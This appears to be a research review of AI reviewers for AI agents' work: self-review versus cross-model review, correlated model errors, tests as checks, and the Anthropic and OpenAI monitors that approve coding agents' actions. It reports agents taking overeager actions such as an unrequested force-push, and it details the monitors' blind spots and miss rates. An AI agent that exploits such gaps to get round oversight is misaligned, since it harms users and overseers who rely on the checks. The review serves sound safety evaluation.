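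| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 percentage points when the same model reviewed its programs in a fresh context, repairing 21 failing programs and breaking 6 working ones. Claude gained nothing, because its review repaired 3 programs and broke 3. Xiang and colleagues say the most likely explanation is that Claude had already checked its drafts more thoroughly. Claude took 86 seconds per problem on its own, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. If so, fresh-context review is most useful for authors that work fast and leave mistakes a careful reader could catch.

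A new conversation shouldn't remove another bias, self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favour its own output over alternatives. Khullar and colleagues distinguish it from self-attribution bias, in which a model's judgement of a single action changes with where the action appears in the conversation. They cite 2024 research showing that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and other work that traces self-preference to familiarity. A model's own text is highly predictable to it, even in a new conversation, and it gives predictable text higher scores. Self-preference can be harmless, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

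Lu and colleagues found a related weakness when models check answers. They tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as both solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems. The verifier received the problem and a proposed answer, so a model checking its own answer was doing something closer to fresh-context review than to self-review, as this report uses the terms. Better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a closely related model had produced.

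### A different model

In the programming study, Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts raised the pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%, repairing 26 programs and breaking 5. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts lowered the pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%, repairing 3 programs and breaking 13. Both changes were statistically significant. The difference between the two final pass rates was not significant, since 13 problems passed only with Claude as the reviewer and 5 passed only with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer.

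Claude was much better than GPT-5.5 at solving these problems, so the results could mean either that Claude is good at reviewing and GPT-5.5 is bad at it, or that review pulls the outcome towards the reviewer's own problem-solving ability. Xiang and colleagues say that their design can't separate the two explanations. They point to older work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, they improved about 70% as much as when Claude reviewed them, so at most the remaining 30% came from using a different model. Some or all of that 30% may reflect Claude's greater skill.

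The experiment also gave the reviewer more power than many reviewers have. It had to return a complete program and was not asked to decide first whether the draft needed changing. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working solution with a different approach that failed the tests. A reviewer that could only accept work or send it back would have raised a false alarm, which wastes time but leaves the working program intact. The drop to 82.8% is therefore stronger evidence against letting a weaker model rewrite a stronger one's work than against letting it raise objections.

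Claude working alone solved 91.4% of the problems for about 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer solved 89.7% for about 44 cents each. For someone who can use either model, having Claude, the stronger one, write the program was cheaper and no less accurate than having it review GPT-5.5's work.

Song's experiment instead compared two ways of using two reviews. One fresh-context review by the author's model plus one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference was statistically significant and looks like good evidence for mixing models.

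However, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in its single review, as many as the two fresh-context reviews together. The author's model found 56 errors in its best run and 37 and 29 in the others, so replacing one of those weaker runs with GPT-5.4 would have helped even if the two models had the same perspective. A fairer test of whether a different perspective helps compares the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 texts where this was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Google's lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, scored an F1 of 24.0% when it saw the same request and text, lower than either kind of review by the author's model.

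The records behind these figures are also weak, as Song explains in detail. The reviews by the author's model survive only as files that another AI session transcribed, with no original output to check them against. Song excluded one self-review run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. An automatic program matched findings to planted errors, and it could credit a finding that named the right line but didn't identify the problem. The program compared findings with Korean descriptions, although 20 of the 30 fresh-context reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have reduced their matches. The headline pairing was also among the best of the available combinations. Mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7% and same-model pairs from 30.0% to 42.7%. Every mixed pair scored higher than every same-model pair, which is mildly encouraging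 for mixed pairs, but the pairs reuse the same few runs.

There were some signs of a real difference in perspective. Fresh-context review had the highest F1 on code, at 40.7% compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when it also had the original request. But on the tutorials, every outside model did better than every kind of review by the author's model. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms came from apparent gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a feature or tool in the text did not exist. Models' training data ends at different dates, so a reviewer with older data may object to a valid command that is missing from that data.

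Lu and colleagues come closer to separating difference from capability, because they tested each verifier on its own answers, on answers from its family (models of different sizes from the same series) and on answers from other families. They measured "verifier gain". If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. This is roughly the improvement in accuracy a user would get by asking the solver for new answers until the verifier accepted one. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest across families. Among pairs from different families, the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

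This is the best evidence here that difference itself helps, but it is not conclusive, because a strong verifier that checks other model families also checks more weak solvers, which have more room for improvement. The models were also smaller and older than those that now run coding agents. The benefit was larger for logic and mathematics, where checking an answer, such as a completed Sudoku, can be much easier than finding it. It was smaller for questions of fact, where the verifier needs the same knowledge as the solver, and if neither has it, a wrong answer gets accepted.

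### How often two reviewers miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers check the same work, and an error survives only if both miss it. The first misses a share m1 of errors and the second a share m2. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share m1·m2. In general, the share that both miss is

m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

Here ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 when they miss errors independently and 1 when they miss exactly the same errors. The formula comes from rearranging the standard definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events.

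If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, m1·m2 is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16.

| Correlation (ρ) | Calculation | Share of errors both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 20% |

A second reviewer cuts the surviving errors from 20% to 4% if its misses are independent of the first reviewer's. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the surviving errors only to 12%, and at a correlation of 1 it catches none of the errors the first reviewer missed.

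The formula also shows why a different reviewer is not always a better one. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of errors. A second copy of the same model would also miss 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' misses. An unrelated but weaker model would miss 50%, with a correlation of 0.1. Either pair would let through 12% of errors, so the weaker model's independence only just makes up for its higher miss rate.

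Song's figures allow a rough estimate of ρ for two real reviewers. In the main comparison, the author's model missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, they would have had about 54 in common. They had 65 in common, which puts ρ at about 0.31. Given the state of the records, this is only an illustration.

The same arithmetic can describe an author and a single reviewer if we assume that the reviewer overlooks an error exactly when it would have made an error on that task itself. If each would get 20% of tasks wrong on its own and their errors are independent, the reviewer catches 80% of the author's errors. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, both would get the same 12% of tasks wrong, so the reviewer misses 12 of every 20 errors and catches only 40%. The assumption about what the reviewer overlooks is too pessimistic for a task like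 Sudoku, where a model can recognise a wrong answer without being able to find the right one.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. One part of the study used 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

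Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. The study predates the current generation of models, so it can't show whether this trend has continued. If it has, better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are the same.

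This agreement rate measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the ρ in the formula depends on how often both are wrong. The agreement rate matters most when the reviewer works out its own answer and compares it with the author's, because a matching wrong answer then looks like confirmation. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers to mark the others. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because a right answer got no credit when the marker's own answer was wrong.

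Later studies of AI judges measured ρ directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

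k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02%.

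People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these errors are debatable. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. The result was similar on a separate task of choosing the better of two responses. Kohli cautions that code review may be different.

Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, that difference would reduce the share both miss from 11% to just over 10%. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

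Other studies found a somewhat larger benefit. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In the 20% example, switching to a reviewer from another family would reduce the share that both reviewers miss from about 12.5% to 9.4%. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but unlike Kohli's panel, they did better together than any one of them alone. The ten openly available models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The benefit evidently varies with the task and the models, but none of the three panels came close to independence.

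A reviewer with a different design may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and, unlike a language model that reasons in words before it answers, writes no text. The study compared Jev's answers with those of three language models on 84 cases where Jev most confidently disagreed with human raters. The language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's kind, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

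Human raters had also disagreed with each other in many of these cases, so not every "error" was a clear mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If they are right, the judges erred together partly because they all lacked the same information, which a model from another company would also lack.

### What each step buys

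Moving the review into a new conversation takes little extra computation. The model has to reread the material, whereas a follow-up question in the author's conversation can reuse earlier computation. The move avoids a bias that made insecure changes up to five times more likely to be approved. With this alternative available, it is hard to justify letting self-review decide anything important, though it can still help an author tidy up its work.

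The benefit of having a different model review the work depends mostly on how good that model is. A stronger reviewer usually helps. A weaker one may still notice something new, but it should not be free to rewrite the work. If two reviewers are equally capable, the better choice is the one whose errors are less like the author's. Which company made a model is only a rough guide to how similar its errors will be. Adding more models helps little. In Song's experiment, a third model raised the share of planted errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

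An organisation could measure the benefit of a second reviewer by giving two candidates, say, 200 known errors from its agent's work and counting how many each misses and how many both miss. If each misses 40 and both miss 35, the second reviewer would catch only 5 more errors. If both miss 10, it would catch 30 more. The set should include some errors that the agent made unprompted, since planted errors may be easier to find.

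For authorisation, reviewing in a new conversation probably matters more than using a different model. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, which included leaked documents and insecure changes, models were much more likely to recognise the danger in a new conversation. None of the cross-model experiments tested whether a different model is better at judging what a user permitted. In the branch example, Claude and GPT might misread "clean up old branches" in the same way, and only the user could correct them.

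## What must a reviewer see or test to judge finished work?

A reviewer can read finished work and give an opinion, or compare the work with something that defines the correct result. For code, that is usually a test, a small program that runs the code on a known input and checks the output. Most of the evidence on this question concerns code, because researchers can establish which work was correct by using tests that neither the author nor the reviewer has seen.

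### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied what happens when nobody checks an agent's work before asking for more. The two Amazon researchers divided the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, each describing a change the projects' developers had once made. Ten agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked through the chains. Each request started a new conversation, but the code stayed as the agent had left it. After each request, a separate program ran the developers' tests, but the agent never saw the tests or received any feedback.

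The agents completed about 95% of requests when they took them one at a time, but on average they finished only 51% of chains. A chain counted as finished if the code passed every test after the twentieth request. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst, with 39%. If we also require that the agent never failed a request or broke anything along the way, the average falls to 39%. Much of the drop from 95% comes from compounding, since an agent that fails 5% of requests gets through 20 without a failure only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

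After one unnoticed mistake in the code, five models also failed the next request about 18 percentage points more often, partly because hard requests tend to follow hard requests. When three of the models attempted the same requests starting from the developers' own code, they failed 9 to 19 points less often than when starting from their own broken code, though chance could explain the smallest of these differences. When the existing code was correct, it made almost no difference whether the agent or a person had written it.

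The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run were wrong almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents test what they wrote instead of what the user asked for.

In one example, GPT-5.6 worked on cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators, which are labels that a programmer puts above a function to change how it behaves. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone, and GPT-5.6 did this correctly. Request 9 was to let programmers stack the three decorators on one function. GPT-5.6 handled this request in a new conversation, where it saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. Its rewrite made stacking work, but the two decorators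 no longer registered anything when used alone. All 41 application tests that it could see passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

A reviewer needs the tests for everything the code already did as well as those for the latest request. In 38.5% of the cases where a chain of requests first went wrong, the new request's tests all passed and only earlier behaviour broke, so a reviewer who checked only the new feature would have approved the change.

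### Reviewers without the developers' tests

Cuadron and Gupta then tested whether a second agent could catch these mistakes. For each of the ten models, they collected 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. Before accepting or rejecting an implementation, a reviewer could run the code and write its own tests, using up to 60 model calls.

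| Reviewer | Wrong implementations accepted | Correct implementations rejected | Pairs where both verdicts were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

The seven lenient reviewers, which included all the Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Overall, 53% of the verdicts were right, compared with 50% for guessing. In most pairs, the reviewer gave the same verdict on the correct implementation and the wrong one.

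Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten, but its approval would only slightly lower the chance that a submission is wrong. If 8.6% of submissions were wrong, as in the chains, about 7.3% of those it accepted would be wrong. Its objections would be more informative, since about 22% of those it rejected would be wrong.

The reviewers wrote and ran tests in 94–98% of reviews, but the verdicts in those reviews were no better. To write a test, someone must decide what the output should be, and the models were often wrong about that. In a separate experiment, four models wrote tests from the written request alone. The developers' correct code passed these sets of tests only 30–56% of the time, so failures were often caused by faulty tests.

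The wrong implementations were a hard sample because they had all been submitted as finished, usually after testing, so the obvious errors were already gone. A reviewer would presumably catch more in a rough draft. But most coding agents now test their work before handing it over, so their reviewers also have to find the errors that are left.

The hidden tests may also be wrong. AI judges examined 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795, about 17%, to tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. If the same share applies to the implementations under review, a perfect reviewer would accept about 17% of those marked wrong, far below the 77–95% that the lenient reviewers accepted.

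Having a different model review the work changed how often the reviewer objected much more than how well it told correct implementations from wrong ones. The three OpenAI reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but 37–52% of other models'. But they also rejected 45–61% of other models' correct implementations, compared with 14–34% of their own.

### What a verdict from outside achieves

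To measure how much the missing check would help, Cuadron and Gupta used the hidden tests as a perfect reviewer. Whenever a request failed, the agent received a message saying only that verification had failed, and it got one chance to repair the work before the next request. The average share of chains finished rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. For three of the ten models, the gain could have been due to chance.

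In a related experiment, agents failed the next request no more often after a successful repair than if the mistake had never happened. Reopening the broken code in a new conversation without the message giving the verdict did not help, so the benefit came from the verdict itself. But the repair rounds also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, and the share of chains in which agents broke working code rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

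Even with perfect verdicts, the agents left about 41% of chains unfinished, partly because a bare verdict contains little information. An agent that learns only that its work failed still understands the request the same way, and if it reruns its own tests, they will pass again. Repeating the verdict tells the agent nothing new about the error, but naming the failed test does. In the cleo example, the failed tests were called `test_argument_decorator` and `test_option_decorator`, which would have directed the agent to the two decorators it had broken.

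Cuadron and Gupta compared the two kinds of feedback on the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 made their repairs in the same conversation as the mistake, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made theirs in a new one, so the two groups' figures aren't directly comparable.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Bare message, one round | Failed tests named, one round | Bare message, up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
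| GPT-5.6 (same conversation) | 30% | 46% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 (same conversation) | 30% | 47% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (new conversation) | 17% | 45% | 29% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (new conversation) | 13% | 37% | 14% |

In the same conversation, naming the tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. In a new conversation, it helped more than four rounds did. But repairs with named tests broke other tests in about 12% of rounds, compared with 5–7% for the bare message, because the agents changed more. Rerunning all the tests after a repair is therefore worthwhile.

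### The cost of false alarms

Real reviewers also reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this on 100 chains of requests by making the perfect reviewer reject a random share of correct submissions. The agents repaired their work in the same conversation where they wrote it. A chain counted as finished only if every request passed on the first try or after one repair.

| | No reviewer | No false alarms | 1 in 10 correct submissions rejected | 1 in 2 rejected |
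|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |

After a single false alarm, in which the reviewer rejected correct work, the agents usually changed something, but the work still passed about 98% of the time. But when the reviewer rejected half of the correct submissions, the false alarms used about a third of all model calls and cancelled most of the benefit. False alarms are probably more harmful when the agent no longer has the original conversation. When 1 in 10 correct submissions was rejected in that arrangement, the agents broke something in 3.5–11.4% of the unnecessary repairs.

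The strict reviewers in the earlier experiment had false alarm rates of 41–58%, close to the worst case here. They also missed 40–55% of the wrong implementations, whereas the simulated reviewer missed none. A chain with one of them as gatekeeper would therefore probably do little better than a chain with no reviewer, and would cost more.

### Something to check against

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, offers an explanation for results like these in *The Specification as Quality Gate*. A reviewer that sees only the code can judge whether it is consistent with itself, but has no independent account of what it was meant to do. If the author left something out, the reviewer can't detect the gap from the code. A reviewer from another company is less likely to share the author's mistakes, but it still sees only the code. Zietsman argues that good review needs both a different reviewer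 and a specification, preferably one that a computer can run, such as "given a list of 10 items and a page size of 5, page 1 contains items 6 to 10" (pages are numbered from 0).

In three small experiments, AI models reviewed short functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, so it needed no specification for those. It did worse on bugs that broke a professional convention. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught this in all five runs, while Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed it every time, and Claude confidently described the swapped values as the official rule. None of the four reviewers ever noticed that another function broke a rule about which medical code can serve as a patient's main diagnosis.

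The fuel example shows how a different model can help, and the medical example shows the limits of that help. However, these are only a few functions. The runnable specifications caught every bug, but Zietsman had written them to target those exact bugs, and he describes the results as directional only.

Cuadron and Gupta's chains support most of this argument with far more data. Different models often failed in the same places. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% expected if the failures were unrelated. In the cleo example, four other models, from three companies, failed the same two tests as GPT-5.6. The test results, by contrast, helped the agents repair their work.

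The chains also show that a specification in ordinary prose is not enough. Every request came with one, averaging about 600 words, and models from three companies had agreed that each was clear enough. The agents still got some requests wrong, and models that wrote tests from the prose often rejected correct code. It helped to have the expected results set by someone who knew what they should be. Even then, the tests covered only the behaviour the developers had thought to check, and didn't measure whether the code was readable or what the user really wanted.

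### Why does review help on short problems?

These results seem to conflict with the large gains Xiang and colleagues found when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, but the reviewer's task was different. Their competition problems came with a complete statement of what the program had to do, and there was no earlier code to break. The reviewer also rewrote the program, so a strong model could solve the problem again without being able to tell whether the existing program was wrong.

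Even on short problems, a reviewer's verdicts can be unreliable. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short Python functions, most with only a few sentences of instructions. The reviewer, an OpenAI model, saw the instructions, some of the tests, and code written by a small Claude model. Of the functions that passed those tests, 110 failed others that Dong had kept hidden. One reading caught 10.7% of these 110. Eight separate readings together caught 30.0% but also wrongly flagged 16.0% of correct functions. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2% and wrongly flagged 36.0% of correct functions.

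Reviewers from those three families missed 57 of the 110 faulty functions in every reading. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these 57, the instructions did not settle what the function should do in the case the hidden test checked. Dong made this comparison only after seeing the results, and no person checked the ratings. If the ratings are right, a more capable reviewer might also have missed these errors, because the instructions lacked the information it needed.

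Review seems to help most when the problem statement is complete. It helps much less with errors that testing has already missed, which are most of the errors left in an agent's finished work.

### Research papers, results and data

A scientific paper often contains evidence of its own mistakes. If the abstract reports a 2.5-fold speed-up and the results section reports 2.25, a reviewer only needs to compare them to notice the discrepancy. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and confirmed that something else in the same paper contradicted each error. The errors included changed numbers, reversed conclusions and false descriptions of figures.

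Two AI models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to check claims against the results, tables and figures. They missed more errors when they were given the figures, and half of the reviews they wrote without the figures described them anyway. Both models are well behind today's best, so current models may find many more errors. Specific instructions probably still help, because a model given only a general request isn't told to make any particular comparison.

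Telling a reviewer to look harder can also produce more false alarms. Alharbi did not count these, but Dong did for a similar change. Dong added one sentence asking the reviewer of the Python functions to look for what the visible tests did not cover. This raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 21.

Dong also compared AI review with mechanical checks on scientific results. One check compared every number in a report against the results file and the record of the program's run. It caught all 49 reports in which the three disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, and 21 of the 23 objections were sound. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that Dong had meant to be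 free of errors, but 8 of these objections identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

The two kinds of check also complemented each other on tables of data. A program with rules based on the data's documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty tables, the AI reviewer caught 65, and together they caught 112. For example, the AI reviewer flagged an impossible average radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres. But the AI reviewer missed every table with duplicated rows, which a few lines of code can find.

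A reviewer needs to know which part of a job the author was supposed to do. In one test on scientific code, each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the reviewer flagged 88% of faulty programs and 69% of correct ones over eight readings, partly because it objected that a single step did not solve everything. When Dong rewrote the instructions to focus on the single step, the reviewer flagged 73% of faulty programs and 36% of correct ones.

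### Which checks to use first

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) proposes a ranking of five kinds of check for agents that work unattended. The highest is a deterministic check, such as whether a program produces an exact expected output. Next come written rules that software can apply, real results that arrive later (for example, after a release), the judgement of an AI model, and approval by a person. Human approval ranks last because it isn't automatic, but the ranking does not mean that people judge worse. Macedo classified 50 published sets of instructions for such agents and found that half relied mainly on a deterministic check and 22% on an AI judge. The paper did not test which checks work best.

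The ladder leaves out who decided what the right result is. An agent's own tests are deterministic, yet in the chains they hardly separated right from wrong. Taking this into account, the evidence supports roughly this order:

| Check | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the author did not write, including those for earlier work | The output with a result fixed in advance | Misses behaviour that nobody thought to test |
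| Mechanical rules | Numbers, units and formats with their sources | Misses an error that is the same everywhere |
| Trying the result | What it does with what the user wanted | Covers only the cases someone tries |
| AI review against a reference | The work with a specification or other document | Misses many errors and flags correct work |
| AI opinion on the work alone | The work with the model's general knowledge | Can't tell what is missing |

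The checks higher in the table should usually come first because they are cheap to repeat and leave less for the AI reviewer to judge. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that running the hidden tests once cost about a tenth of a cent, not counting the work of writing them. The AI reviewer is still useful for errors that no rule covers, such as the consistently wrong results in Dong's reports.

If no test exists, the user who requested the work can often supply one without reading any code. Suppose an agent has written a script that deletes merged branches every night. The user can make a copy of the project with two merged branches and one unmerged branch, run the script, and see whether only the unmerged one remains. An AI model can suggest more cases, but someone who knows what the script is for should confirm the expected results, because models often get them wrong.

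Some results, such as the layout of a web page, are hard to specify in advance. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try a feature before they ask for anything that builds on it, and to describe what they saw if it fails. For example, "The menu covers the search box on a phone" is much more useful to the agent than "this is wrong".

Sometimes an AI's opinion is the only check available, for example when nobody has time to try the result. The reviewer should then get the original request, a clear statement of which part the author was asked to do, and any document the work has to agree with. The reviewer should also give specific evidence for each objection, such as an input that makes the code fail, so software or a person can confirm the problem before the author changes anything. If the reviewer has no objections, the work should still count as unchecked.

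## Does an AI reviewer catch more than a person who approves each step?

Tests and specifications help check finished work, but a command that deletes a database does its damage as soon as it runs. Coding agents have usually asked the user to approve or reject such commands through permission prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer an AI reviewer that answers in the user's place. Anthropic announced in August that its reviewer would replace most prompts in new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

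In the published comparisons, the AI reviewer catches far more than people who approve one prompt after another. However, Anthropic ran or paid for those comparisons, and the people in them seem to have largely stopped reading the prompts. Independent researchers have found that auto mode lets through most harmful actions when the user's request is vague or the harm is hidden inside a script.

### How auto mode decides

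Auto mode lets many actions through without review. The agent can read and search files, run commands that the user has allowed in advance, and edit most files in the project folder, where version control usually makes a bad edit easy to undo. A separate Claude model reviews other shell commands (text commands to the operating system), web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of sub-agents. Some users have written rules that allow every command starting with "python", which would let the agent do almost anything, so auto mode suspends those rules.

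The reviewer starts with a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons before it decides. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower review is rarely necessary.

The slower review removes most of the filter's false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the filter had blocked. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two steps together blocked 0.4%. Adding the slower review also raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

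The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Hiding tool output protects the reviewer from prompt injection, in which text in a file or web page contains instructions meant to take over an agent. The agent still reads that text, so a separate filter scans it first and adds a warning if it looks suspicious.

Anthropic also tested other designs, and the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it could see the agent's explanations and the tool output. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The drawback of the chosen design is that the reviewer lacks some facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. Anthropic has since made an exception for commands that would discard unsaved changes in Git. Before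 these run, the software checks for such changes and gives the reviewer the result.

Auto mode reviews the handover to a sub-agent, each action the sub-agent takes as it works, and then the whole job before the main agent reads the result. The final review can only attach a warning, since the actions have already happened.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. At launch, auto mode ended an unattended run at this point, since there was nobody to prompt. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false alarms, but it gives a persistent agent more attempts.

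### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in its project folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Nobody reviews what it does inside these limits. If it needs to go beyond them, it sends a request, which Auto-review passes to a second Codex agent.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

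An agent whose action is denied is also told not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval but can still refuse if the company's policy doesn't let users make that exception, according to OpenAI's documentation.

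Auto-review therefore depends heavily on where the sandbox's limits are. If the agent wrecks a file it is allowed to edit, no request reaches the reviewer. Auto mode also doesn't review edits to project files, although it reviews most shell commands that could have the same effect.

### What the companies measured

| Reviewer | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% |
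| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto-review | Real requests that OpenAI staff had approved | Denied 0.9% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

These figures don't show that Auto-review is better than auto mode at stopping overeager actions. OpenAI wrote its overeager cases for the test, whereas Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions, and real cases may be harder. Anthropic's set is also small, with about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any harm nobody noticed.

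The 0.9% for Auto-review is based on the assumption that every request a user approved was harmless. But Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of those denials may have been right. The result for prompt injections also depends on what the test includes. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering, the share of attacks caught fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly let those cases through because they weren't serious enough to block.

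### When does a request count as consent?

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the agent force-pushed, which replaces a branch's history on the server with the agent's own version. The user had never mentioned overwriting the history. In other cases, the reviewer took the user's approval of one action as permission for similar ones. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

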